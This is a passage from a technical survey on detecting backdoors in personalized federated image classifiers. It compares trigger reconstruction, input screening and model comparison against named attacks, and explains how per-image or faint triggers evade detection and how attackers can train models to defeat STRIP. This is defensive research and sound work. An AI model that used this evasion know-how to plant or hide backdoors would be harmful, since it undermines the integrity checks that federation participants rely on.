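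A model that Client 3 trains entirely alone avoids that risk but is probably too inaccurate to help. It would disagree with the federated model on many photographs, which would remove most of the benefit of pairing. If its score were used as the target $a^*$, the target would be so low that a backdoored federated model could easily meet it.

### Triggers that occur naturally in local data

Held-out data can reveal a backdoor directly if they contain the trigger, which is possible when the attacker uses a natural feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls in CIFAR-10, and used each feature as a trigger. The green cars are a fraction $p=0.0006$ of the 50,000 training images, so mislabelling all of them would lower overall accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. But a client with even one green car in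 its held-out data could detect the attack.

If a client's $n$ photographs are independent draws, the chance that at least one contains the feature is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Feature | Chance with 100 photographs | Chance with 500 photographs | Photographs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green car | 5.8% | 25.9% | 5,000 |
| Racing stripe | 4.1% | 18.9% | 7,100 |
| Striped wall | 2.4% | 11.3% | 12,500 |

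Client 3 is better placed than the table suggests because it has so many automobiles. About 0.6% of the automobiles in CIFAR-10's training set are green. A held-out sample of 100 photographs would include about 58 automobiles, which gives a 29% chance of at least one green car. The chance rises to 83% across all 292 of the client's automobiles, and under full sharing the client could run the received model on all of them before adapting it. In real federations the draws are not independent, since someone who owns a green car may photograph it often while most other people have no pictures of one.

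Client 3 may have an image that triggers the backdoor and still not recognise the attack. A model with 90% accuracy makes about ten errors on 100 photographs, and a green car classified as "bird" looks like another ordinary error. Client 3 would have to inspect the errors and notice that several were green cars with the same wrong label. If it trains on those photographs with their correct labels before checking, it may remove these errors but only part of the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the green-car backdoor faded sooner than the striped-wall one, and suspect this is because green cars are closer to what honest clients already have.

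An attacker therefore has reason to prefer rare features, because honest clients are less likely to notice a backdoor that uses them or to remove it through training. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) builds its attacks from inputs that look easy to classify but are unlikely to appear in anyone's training or test data. Everyday triggers are riskier for the attacker. *Beyond Corner Patches* cites earlier work, outside federated learning, that used eyeglasses and scarves. If 2% of a client's portraits showed such a scarf, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

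Experiments usually keep the images that could expose such an attack out of clients' local data, so how often clients would have them in practice is unknown. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave images with the chosen features only to the attacker, and Andreina and colleagues kept such images from every validating client. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) removes the images that match its striped-background trigger from both the clients' training data and the test set.

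## Reconstructing a possible trigger from the model

Client 3's photographs probably do not contain the attacker's trigger, but the client can search for a pattern that acts like one. If covering a few pixels makes its model label almost any photograph "frog", the model probably has a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) proposed this search, and Fan et al. and Lyu et al. later ran it against attacks on personalized models.

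The search relies on a backdoor being a shortcut. In a clean model, one pattern that turns trucks, horses and ships alike into frogs has to cover much of each picture. In a backdoored model, the attacker's 3×3 corner patch does the same job with nine pixels. If $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ is the size of the smallest change that sends every image to label $i$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger for the target class $t$, then Wang and colleagues expect

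$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\ne t}\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

For each label, the client can measure the smallest input change that makes the model predict that label, then look for a label whose change is unusually small. It therefore does not need to know the trigger or the target class in advance.

### Searching for the smallest pattern

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ holds the colours to paste onto the image. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces what was there. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and for each colour channel $c$, the altered image is

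$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

A mask value of 1 overwrites the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and 0.1 blends in a little of the pattern. With $A(x,m,\Delta)$ standing for the altered image, the client picks a label $y_t$ and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(y_t,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,|m|\qquad\text{for } x\in X,$$

where $X$ is its set of clean images, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The first term falls as the model assigns more of the altered images to $y_t$. In the second term, $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises size.

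The client solves this by gradient descent, as in training, but it adjusts the mask and pattern and leaves the model's parameters fixed. Wang and colleagues change $\lambda$ during the search so that the final pattern makes the model assign the chosen label to more than 99% of the images. The client then repeats the search for each of the other labels.

The test's running time grows with the number of labels. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and the whole test took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Testing a model with ten labels should take minutes on similar hardware, though a phone would be slower.

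### The anomaly index

Suppose Client 3 runs the ten searches and gets the mask sizes below. These are invented numbers to illustrate how mask sizes determine the test's result.

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 62 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Automobile | 71 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Bird | 55 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Cat | 58 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Deer | 60 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 64 | 1 | 0.1 |
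| Frog | 8 | 55 | 6.7 |
| Horse | 67 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ship | 73 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Truck | 69 | 6 | 0.7 |

The median mask size is 63. The median of the distances in the third column, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. For label $t$ with mask size $s_t$, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{median}_i\,|s_i-\mathrm{median}(s)|}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Here the denominator is 8.15, so the index for "frog" is $55/8.15=6.7$. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks because these only show that a label is hard to reach. In this example, they would flag any label with a mask smaller than about 47 pixels.

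With medians, one extreme mask size has little effect on the measure of spread. If the score used the mean and standard deviation instead, the tiny "frog" mask would inflate that measure, and "frog" would score only 2.7.

According to Wang and colleagues, a label with an index above 2 is an outlier with more than 95% probability. That probability is for one label, but Client 3 checks ten. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution, each would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre 2.3% of the time. The chance of at least one of the ten doing so would be $1-0.977^{10}$, or about 21%. Real mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution, so a client can learn the true false positive rate only by testing models it knows are clean.

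### Results on centrally trained models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models: one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and four for faces. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. There were only five distinct clean models, because two of the backdoored models came from the same original. Five is too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a test that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

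The search also worked with little data. When Wang and colleagues used half of each test set in place of the training data, the scores still separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. For one of the face-recognition tasks, that meant 325 photographs of 65 people, fewer than Client 3 has. But Client 3's photographs are much less evenly spread, which can distort the mask sizes.

The reconstructed pattern often differed from the attacker's trigger. For the white squares, it appeared in the right place but was usually a little smaller, such as 14.7 pixels instead of 16 on the traffic signs. For a larger square trigger from another attack, the search found a pattern less than a tenth of the size in a different part of the image. The model had learned to respond to a broader range of patterns than the attacker intended, and the search found a smaller one that worked. Detection is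 still possible because it requires only that the mask be unusually small.

Large triggers can defeat the comparison between labels. On the traffic signs, the index fell below 2 once the white square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. On the digits, the test still worked with squares covering up to 18% of the image. The PFedBA trigger that Lyu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 is an 8×8 patch, or 6% of the image, so its size alone should not prevent detection.

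An attacker can also plant backdoors for many labels, so that small masks are no longer unusual. Wang and colleagues could detect up to three target classes out of ten on the digits, but the outlier test failed on the traffic signs once more than eight of the 43 labels had triggers. The individual searches still recovered the triggers, so a person inspecting the patterns might have noticed them. In personalized federated learning, Fan and colleagues trained a separate trigger generator for every CIFAR-10 class, and Bad-PFL still succeeded 96.4% of the time under FedRep. They did not run Neural Cleanse on those models, but when every label is a target, there is no clean majority to compare against.

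A search for one pattern that works on every class can miss a backdoor that affects only some classes. If the backdoor makes the model label only green cars as birds, there may be no small pattern that also makes it label frogs and ships as birds. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of source and target labels, which worked on a digit model with one such backdoor. Ten labels require 90 searches, and each can use only the client's images of the source class. The method also assumes that the client can imitate the trigger by pasting a pattern in a fixed position, which suits a sticker better than a car's colour.

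### Scores on personalized models

The most direct evidence for Client 3 comes from a small experiment by Fan and colleagues. They trained a ResNet10 network on CIFAR-10 with FedRep, took the personalized models of the first ten honest clients, and ran Neural Cleanse on them using the CIFAR-10 test set. They report the average index of the target class for four attacks, including LF-Attack, which concentrates on the layers that matter most to the backdoor. The success rates below come from their main FedRep experiment.

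| Attack | Attack success under FedRep | Anomaly index of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 28.4% | 5.8 |
| LF-Attack | 12.8% | 5.7 |
| PFedBA | not reported | 4.9 |
| Bad-PFL | 98.0% | 2.2 |

The average index for labels other than the target was 1.9, so Bad-PFL's target label was barely distinguishable from them, while the target labels of the other three attacks stood out. Bad-PFL also came closest to normal on STRIP, a test that screens inputs instead of models.

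The scores fall in the order expected if attacks that resemble the model's ordinary task leave less of a trace. However, the attacks also differed in how often they succeeded, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of this resemblance.

The scores do not match the danger to the client. LF-Attack succeeded 12.8% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing, yet its index was more than twice that of an attack that almost always worked. The backdoor may be dormant, with Neural Cleanse strengthening or reshaping the pattern until the client's private head responds to it. Or the target class may be easy to reach even in a clean model. The index of the same class in unattacked models would distinguish the two explanations, but Fan and colleagues do not give it.

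These averages do not show how many models Client 3's test would flag. An average of 4.9 could mean that all ten models scored near 4.9, or that five scored 8 and five scored 1.8. In the second case, a cut-off of 2 would miss half the models. Fan and colleagues report no detection rate, no false positive rate and no results for whole models without a backdoor.

The average of 1.9 for innocent labels suggests a risk of false alarms. The index divides by the median distance, so half of the ten labels in any model score about 0.67 or less. For the nine innocent labels to average 1.9, the four or five furthest from the median must average about 3. Some of these may have unusually large masks, which Neural Cleanse does not flag, but unless nearly all of them do, the usual cut-off of 2 would flag many innocent labels. A cut-off of 4 would be below the averages for the three older attacks, but it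 would miss a typical model attacked with Bad-PFL.

Client 3 would also have worse data. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, whereas Client 3 has 500 images, only two of them frogs. The experiment therefore measures what Neural Cleanse can find in a personalized model with plentiful, balanced data, which an honest client lacks.

### Failed removal and failed detection

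Lyu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about PFedBA. They had honest clients use Neural Cleanse to remove backdoors. After reconstructing a trigger, a client can add it to correctly labelled images and retrain the model on them, or it can switch off the neurons that respond to it. On Fashion-MNIST, across ten personalization methods, PFedBA still succeeded between 70.6% and 79.1% of the time. The results for clients that fine-tune the global model were typical:

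| Attack on Fashion-MNIST | Success before Neural Cleanse | Success after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Neurotoxin | 48.2% | 20.3% |
| CerP (slightly adjusts a given trigger) | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| PFedBA | 97.4% | 77.0% |

On N-BaIoT, a dataset of network traffic from household devices, PFedBA kept a success rate of 70.2% to 94.6%, while no older attack exceeded 39.9%. Lyu and colleagues infer that Neural Cleanse cannot distinguish a PFedBA model from a clean one, but Fan and colleagues describe PFedBA's fixed triggers as easy to detect.

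Lyu and colleagues measured only the final success rate, so the removal figures do not show whether detection failed. Neural Cleanse may have failed to detect the backdoor, either by flagging no label or by flagging the wrong one. It may also have flagged the right label but reconstructed a pattern too different from the real trigger for the retraining to help, or the retraining may have been too weak.

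In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the difference between the reconstructed pattern and the attacker's trigger caused one removal method to fail, though another worked. Neural Cleanse had correctly detected a backdoor in one of their face-recognition models, with an anomaly index above 3. They switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed pattern. That pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model instead on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed pattern added cut the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

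In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuned models that had not been attacked had a clean accuracy of 92.3% with no defence and 89.8% after Neural Cleanse, so the procedure apparently altered clean models too. Either it raised false alarms on them, or the clients applied the removal step without first requiring an alarm. If they skipped the alarm, the results don't measure detection.

The two papers also tested under different conditions. Fan and colleagues used colour photographs and the whole balanced test set. Lyu and colleagues used small greyscale clothing images and a much smaller network. They split the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, so most clients had few classes. If each client searched with only its own images, as it would have to in practice, its reconstruction may have been poor. Both results can therefore be correct, since PFedBA's target class may stand out when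 an examiner has plenty of data while its backdoor still survives a client's attempt to remove it.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

Bad-PFL evades the search, and more data would not fix this, because Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that work on every image, whereas Bad-PFL computes new noise for each image. The noise that makes the model classify a truck as a frog may do nothing to a ship, so the attack can succeed on both images even if no single small pattern works on both. The inequality behind Neural Cleanse, $\delta_{\forall\to t}\le|T_t|$, holds only if the same trigger works on every image. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as having such a trigger, and treat changes made separately for each image as another kind of attack.

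Measuring size by the mask also makes faint noise look large. Bad-PFL changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, but it can change all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. To change every pixel by 8/255, Neural Cleanse would need a mask value of at least 0.03 at each one, for a total of about 32. That minimum assumes the pattern's colours differ from the image's by the full brightness range. If they differ by only half the range, the total is 64, about the same as for the innocent labels in the worked example. Even if one fixed noise pattern worked on every image, Neural Cleanse might therefore not flag its mask as unusual.

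BAERASER is a removal method that reconstructs triggers and then trains the model to forget them. Fan and colleagues applied it to seven attacks under FedRep on CIFAR-10, and the results suggest that variation between images accounts for much of the difficulty. For comparison, they report each attack's success against MAD, a defence that looks for malicious updates during training and does not reconstruct triggers.

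| Attack | Trigger | Success after BAERASER | Success against MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Fixed | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| LF-Attack | Fixed | 15.2% | 10.5% |
| BapFL | Fixed | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| PFedBA | Fixed | 31.9% | 55.9% |
| IBA | Computed for each image | 79.0% | 55.6% |
| Perdoor | Computed for each image | 84.1% | 46.9% |
| Bad-PFL | Computed for each image | 91.5% | 90.7% |

The most useful comparison is between PFedBA, which uses a fixed trigger, and IBA, whose trigger changes with the image. The two attacks did equally well against MAD, but after BAERASER, PFedBA's success rate was 47 points lower than IBA's. Some of the other low success rates are weaker evidence, because LF-Attack barely worked under FedRep even before BAERASER. These results measure removal and give no detection rates, but they suggest that reconstruction recovers something useful about fixed triggers and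 much less about triggers that change with the image.

A client could in principle search for a function that computes a trigger from each image, as the attacker does, but this could raise false alarms. Neural networks are generally sensitive to small changes tailored to an image, so a flexible enough search could probably find such changes for every label in a clean model too. The client would have to show that one label was easier to reach than the rest, and such a difference is less likely with Bad-PFL because it relies on features that all clean models learn.

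### Reconstructing triggers during training

Clients can also use reconstruction without deciding whether a backdoor is present. In *FLIP*, a defence by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, each honest client searches for patterns that change the predictions of the global model it receives. It pastes these patterns onto its own images, keeps the correct labels and trains on them together with the ordinary images. The server then averages the clients' updates, so the honest clients' training counteracts the attacker's. When in use, the model also rejects inputs it classifies with low confidence.

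Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP against attackers who took part in every round:

| Data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLIP | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.9% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 17.7% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 22.9% | 77.8% | 71.3% |

Most of the eight server-side defences in the comparison left attack success above 60% on all three datasets. Krum, which keeps only the client update closest to its neighbours, was an exception. It did better than FLIP on MNIST but reduced clean accuracy to 40.3% on CIFAR-10. FLIP also lowered clean accuracy by about seven points on the two harder datasets, a substantial loss for a client that may not be under attack.

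The results show that clients with uneven data can reconstruct patterns good enough to weaken a backdoor. The search works with pairs of classes, and ideally the client trains on patterns that turn each class into the other. A client with too few images of one class trains on patterns for only one direction, as Client 3 would probably have to do for frogs.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified case, a logistic-regression model trained by one honest and one malicious client. If $\delta$ is the real trigger and $\delta+\epsilon$ the reconstructed one, they derive a bound $\alpha$ such that whenever

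$$\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\alpha,$$

the model's loss on triggered images is at least as high with the defence as without it. In other words, if no pixel of the reconstruction is too far from the real trigger, the defence does not help the attacker. An honest client cannot check this condition, because it does not know $\delta$. The theorem also gives no limit on how often the attack still succeeds.

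FLIP protects Client 3 only indirectly and depends on other honest clients running it too. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on the global model, not on personalized ones. They considered only fixed patches and left other kinds of trigger to future work. FLIP does not flag backdoors, so it has no detection rate, and Client 3 would still not know whether its own model had one.

### Searching inside the network

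Triggers that differ in their pixels may have similar effects deeper in the model. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a detector that searches the model's internal features, rather than its input images, for the backdoor and its target class. The detector doesn't need the training set, and the paper reports that it works well on backdoors planted in various ways and compares favourably with many published defences. The work concerns classifiers with poisoned training data in general, so it doesn't show how well the search would work on personalized federated models.

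In its simplest form, a search of this kind would replace the mask and pattern with a single shift $v$ in the model's features. For each label $t$, the client would look for the smallest $v$ for which

$$h(\phi(x)+v)=t$$

on nearly all of its images, where $\phi$ is the part of the network before the chosen layer and $h$ is the part after it. A patch, a faint overlay and noise computed for each image could all produce roughly the same shift. The cluster of triggered images that Qin and colleagues found in FedRep's features suggests that at least some backdoors do this. It is less clear that the search would expose Bad-PFL. Fan and colleagues found that the features its generator produces overlap with those of real images from the target class, so the corresponding shift might be no smaller than the one a clean model needs.

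Under FedRep, a client that searches at the output of the shared extractor tests only its private head, which the attacker has never trained. The search would then measure how easily a shift can make that head predict each label, and could miss a backdoor in the extractor. To test the shared layers, the client would have to start the search at an earlier layer, so that the shift passes through some of the layers the attacker helped to train.

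## Screening inputs and comparing the model with a trusted one

Client 3 has never seen the trigger, so it has to guess when trying to reconstruct it. Once the attacker uses the backdoor, an image containing the trigger reaches the client's model, and the client can check whether the model responds to it strangely. The client can also compare its model with another that it has more reason to trust.

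### Blending an input with clean images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned the strength of a trigger into a way of detecting it. If a corner patch makes the model label any picture "frog", it should still do so after the client lays another picture over the first. An ordinary photograph of a truck has no such hold on the answer, and blending it with a dog should leave the model unsure. The test has four steps:

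1. For an incoming image $x$, the client draws $N$ clean images from its held-out data.
2. It blends $x$ with each of them, which gives $N$ mixed images.
3. It runs the model on each mixed image and computes the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is.
4. It averages the $N$ entropies and flags $x$ if the average is below a threshold.

With $y_{n,i}$ the probability that the model gives to class $i$ on the $n$th mixed image, and $M$ the number of classes, the score is

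$$H(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

With ten classes, the entropy of one prediction ranges from zero, when the model is certain, to $\log_2 10\approx3.32$. The invented predictions below show the calculation for a truck image with and without the corner patch, using $N=3$.

| Blended with | Clean truck | Entropy | Truck with patch | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
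| Automobile | truck 60%, automobile 40% | 0.97 | frog 99%, truck 1% | 0.08 |
| Dog | truck 50%, dog 50% | 1.00 | frog 98%, dog 2% | 0.14 |
| Ship | truck 90%, ship 10% | 0.47 | frog 99%, ship 1% | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.81 | | 0.10 |

To set the threshold, the client scores a set of clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores and chooses an acceptable false positive rate. The client needs neither a trigger nor a second model known to be clean, which is an advantage over Neural Cleanse. In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a 1% false positive rate put the threshold at 0.28. All 2,000 triggered images scored below the threshold.

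Client 3 can set its threshold only roughly. If it estimates the same mean and standard deviation from 100 photographs, the standard error of the 1% threshold is about 0.06. An error of that size would change the true false positive rate from 1% to either 0.6% or 1.6%, depending on its direction.

STRIP also handles some attacks that defeat Neural Cleanse. It separated clean from triggered images perfectly when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image. When Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers, one for each CIFAR-10 label, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. On traffic signs, it needed only ten blends, which took 6.1 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

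The formula measures how confident the model is about each blend but not whether the labels agree across blends, a weakness that matters for personalized models. A model that confidently answers "dog" for one blend and "ship" for another gets the same low score as one that always answers "frog". Uneven data could also lower the score. More than half of Client 3's photographs are automobiles, so an incoming automobile would mostly be blended with other automobiles, and the model might remain confident even without a backdoor. Drawing equal numbers of blending images from each class would help, although Client 3 has only two photographs of frogs.

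### STRIP on personalized models

Fan and colleagues ran STRIP on the same ten personalized models that they examined with Neural Cleanse. They report these average entropies:

| Images | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 |
| With LF-Attack trigger | 0.12 |
| With Neurotoxin trigger | 0.13 |
| With PFedBA trigger | 0.25 |
| With Bad-PFL trigger | 0.77 |

Bad-PFL again comes closest to normal, probably because STRIP relies on the trigger overpowering the rest of the image. Blending weakens Bad-PFL's faint noise and adds features of another class that the noise was not designed to suppress.

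Fan and colleagues report average scores without standard deviations, so, as with Neural Cleanse, their results do not give an error rate. Suppose that clean and Bad-PFL images both had normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.30, as the clean images did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 1% false positive rate would then put the threshold at 0.22, and STRIP would catch about 3% of Bad-PFL images. It might also miss a large share of PFedBA's images, because their average of 0.25 is just above that threshold. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the threshold would be 0.80 and STRIP would catch about 75% of Bad-PFL images.

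The two lowest average entropies seem too low given how rarely those attacks worked. Under FedRep, LF-Attack fooled the personalized models on only 12.8% of triggered images. If the other 87.2% behaved like clean images, with an average entropy of 0.92, the overall average would be at least 0.80. The same calculation for Neurotoxin, which succeeded 28.4% of the time, gives a minimum of 0.66. Fan and colleagues may have scored only images on which the attack worked, or the triggers may have made the models' predictions more confident without changing them to the target class. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the figures are weak evidence that STRIP detects the triggers of backdoors that a private head has left mostly inactive.

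An attacker that knows about STRIP can also train the model to evade it. Gao and colleagues did this by blending triggered images with clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training data. Triggered and clean images then had similar entropies, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the clean images' entropy rose above 3.0, near the maximum, so a client could have noticed the manipulation from its clean data alone. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoided this by adding penalties that kept the entropies of both triggered and clean images close to those of a clean model. In personalized federated learning, the attacker doesn't control the last stage of training, and an honest client's adaptation might undo such fine adjustments, but none of these experiments tested that.

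Gao and colleagues also concede that STRIP is unsuited to detecting triggers that work only on images from certain classes, because blending in an image from another class can stop the trigger from working.

Screening can catch an attack only once the attacker sends a triggered image, so any earlier alarm is false. At a false positive rate of 1%, a client that classifies 1,000 photographs a day would get about ten false alarms a day, perhaps for months.

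A client can learn more from an alarm by running a further test. SentiNet, an earlier method that Gao and colleagues compare with their own, finds the region of an image that most influenced the model's answer and pastes it onto other images. If the model classified most of Client 3's held-out photographs as "frog" after the suspicious region was pasted onto them, that would be evidence that the model itself has a backdoor. This test works much better for a small patch than for noise spread over the whole picture.

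### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

A triggered image may also leave signs inside the network. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026) look for these signs in federations where clients encrypt their updates. The server cannot read the encrypted updates, so the defence examines the finished global model while it is in use.

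One defence runs a small clean dataset through the model to find neurons that barely respond to it. It uses the same data to set a normal level of activity and a threshold for each class. If these quiet neurons become unusually active on a new image, the defence rejects the model's prediction. It detected all the poisoned images in an attack with a 99% success rate on a model with 90% clean accuracy, but this main result is reported without a false positive rate.

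Client 3 could run this test on its personalized model, because the test needs only the model and some clean images. It might have an advantage over STRIP, since the shared layers' response to a trigger might show up even when the client's private head still gives the right label. But the client's clean dataset has almost no frogs, so neurons that respond to frogs will look quiet in it and could then set off an alarm when a real frog appears. The threshold for "frog", the class the attacker chose, would be based on two photographs. Bad-PFL poses a different problem because it works through features that real frogs also have, so the neurons it activates may not be quiet on clean images.

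*FLAIN* (2024) starts from the same idea about quiet neurons but uses it to change the model's weights, which makes it a removal method.

### Methods that search for poisoned training examples

Two well-known detection methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for poisoned examples in a training set. Activation clustering compares the hidden-layer activations of all the examples that the model assigns to one label. The model may label both real frogs and trucks carrying the trigger as "frog", but it does so for different reasons, so their activations should form two groups. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of one class vary most and treats the examples furthest along it as suspect.

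Both methods need the poisoned examples, which in a federation are on the attacker's device. Client 3's photographs are clean, so the methods would find no poison in them even if its model had a working backdoor. A procedure that always divides a class into two groups might also separate red automobiles from white ones, and a client that mistook the smaller group for poison would discard good data. Gao and colleagues exclude both methods from their setting because an attacker is very unlikely to hand over its poisoned data.

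The methods could become useful if the client keeps the images it receives during use. Among several hundred stored images that the model labelled "frog", a cluster of trucks and ships would stand out, and a person could check it for a shared pattern. Like other forms of input screening, this can't reveal the backdoor until the attacker uses it.

### Choosing a trusted model

Input screening compares a model's response to a given input with its responses to clean images. A client with a second model can also compare the two models' predictions, activations or weights. The meaning of a difference depends on where the second model came from.

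If the personalized model labels a patched truck "frog" and a model that Client 3 trained alone labels it "truck", the disagreement points to the backdoor. But the local model is weaker and disagrees about many other images too. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that on MNIST the worst client's model had an error rate of 29% when clients trained alone, compared with 10% when they averaged their models.

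Two models with those error rates must disagree on at least 19% of ordinary images and may disagree on as many as 39%. A client that flagged every disagreement would therefore have a false positive rate of at least 19%, whereas Gao and colleagues ran STRIP at 1%. Client 3 would do worst on frogs, the class that matters most, because its local model was trained on two frogs and would seldom predict "frog". Nearly every real frog would cause the same disagreement as a triggered truck. A client with enough data to train an accurate local model would avoid this problem but would have little need for the federation.

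An earlier global model is usually more accurate than a local one, so it should disagree less with the current model on ordinary images. It is most useful for following up an alarm. If STRIP flags an image that the current model labels "frog" but a copy from 200 rounds ago labels "truck", the client has a reason to look closer. As with the comparison of errors, this works only if the earlier model is clean.

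Comparing the received model with the personalized one shows what the client's own training changed, so it reveals a backdoor only if that training removed it. In that case, the received model classifies a truck image containing the trigger as "frog", while the personalized model classifies it as "truck". If the backdoor has survived, both models classify the image as "frog" and the comparison shows no difference. Under FedRep, the client cannot make this comparison directly because the part of the model it receives has no head.

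### Activations and weights

Comparing activations can show differences that don't change the predicted label, such as the activations of triggered images clustering together. If one model was trained starting from the other, the client can compare them neuron by neuron. It can't compare separately trained models this way, because a neuron in one has no counterpart in the other.

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing relationships between images. For each model, it measures the distance between the output vectors for every pair of clean images. One model's outputs for trucks and automobiles may be close together while another's are far apart. The difference between two models is $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their lists of distances. The same calculation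 would work on hidden-layer activations, which CrowdGuard, a defence that relies on several clients, examines for backdoors.

The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious clients caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 97.6%. But it runs on the server, using an equal number of clean images from each class and updates from many clients, and flags the models that differ most from the others. Client 3 has only two or three models to compare, and its largest balanced sample would be two photographs per class, or 190 pairs of images. It could calculate the difference between its models but would have little basis for judging how large a difference is normal.

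Comparing weights requires no images. Fang and colleagues use it in BALANCE, a defence for federations without a server, in which clients exchange models directly with a set of neighbours. Client $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model in round $t$ only if

$$\|w_i-w_j\|\le\gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|w_i\|,$$

where $w_i$ is its own newly trained model and $T$ is the total number of rounds. With their settings, $\gamma=0.3$ and $\kappa=1$, the permitted distance shrinks from 30% of the size of the client's own weights to 11%, since honest models should grow more alike as training proceeds. The client averages the models it accepts and gives the result equal weight with its own. Too strict a limit rejects honest neighbours, and too loose a one lets malicious models in.

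Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE with a fifth of the clients malicious. The figures below are for the worst-affected honest client under their backdoor attack.

| Data | Error, plain averaging | Attack success, plain averaging | Error, BALANCE | Attack success, BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| MNIST, three classes per client | 90% | 100% | 11% | 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 100% | 17% | 2% |
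| Motion data from smartphones | 82% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

With plain averaging, the attack in these experiments raised the error rate on clean MNIST images to 90%, about what a model would score if it gave every digit the same label. Any client with a few held-out images would have noticed. Fang and colleagues also tried an attacker that knows the rule and makes only small changes to honest models, but it aimed to raise the error rate, not to plant a backdoor. A distance limit stops only models that move too far. Lyu and colleagues found that PFedBA moved the model about half as far as plain poisoning did, which suggests that a careful backdoor may stay within the limit.

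BALANCE also compensates for the weakness of local models by making them less independent. Half of the client's model comes from accepted neighbours in every round, which makes it accurate enough to serve as a standard. If a backdoor enters through changes small enough to pass the test, the client's model gradually acquires it, and later backdoored models will look closer to normal. Fang and colleagues prove that the client's loss on ordinary data stays near its minimum despite malicious neighbours, but this doesn't rule out a backdoor that leaves performance on ordinary data unchanged.

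Client 3 could not use BALANCE as it stands, because its server sends it an average, not the other clients' individual models. *Priv-PFL* (Aghabagherloo, Sarenche and colleagues, 2025) extends BALANCE to personalized learning and moves the comparisons to the server. Clients encrypt their models, and the server checks the distances without decrypting the models, applying a separate limit for each client. For each client, it then averages the models that pass that client's test.

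Comparing encrypted models is slow, so Aghabagherloo and colleagues skip comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones. Let $r_i$ be the greatest distance that client $i$ permits. If $i$ accepts $j$ and $r_i\le r_j$, then $j$ must accept $i$, because the distance is the same in both directions. If $r_i\le r_j/2$, then $j$ must also accept every other client $k$ that $i$ accepts, since

$$\|w_j-w_k\|\le\|w_j-w_i\|+\|w_i-w_k\|\le 2r_i\le r_j .$$

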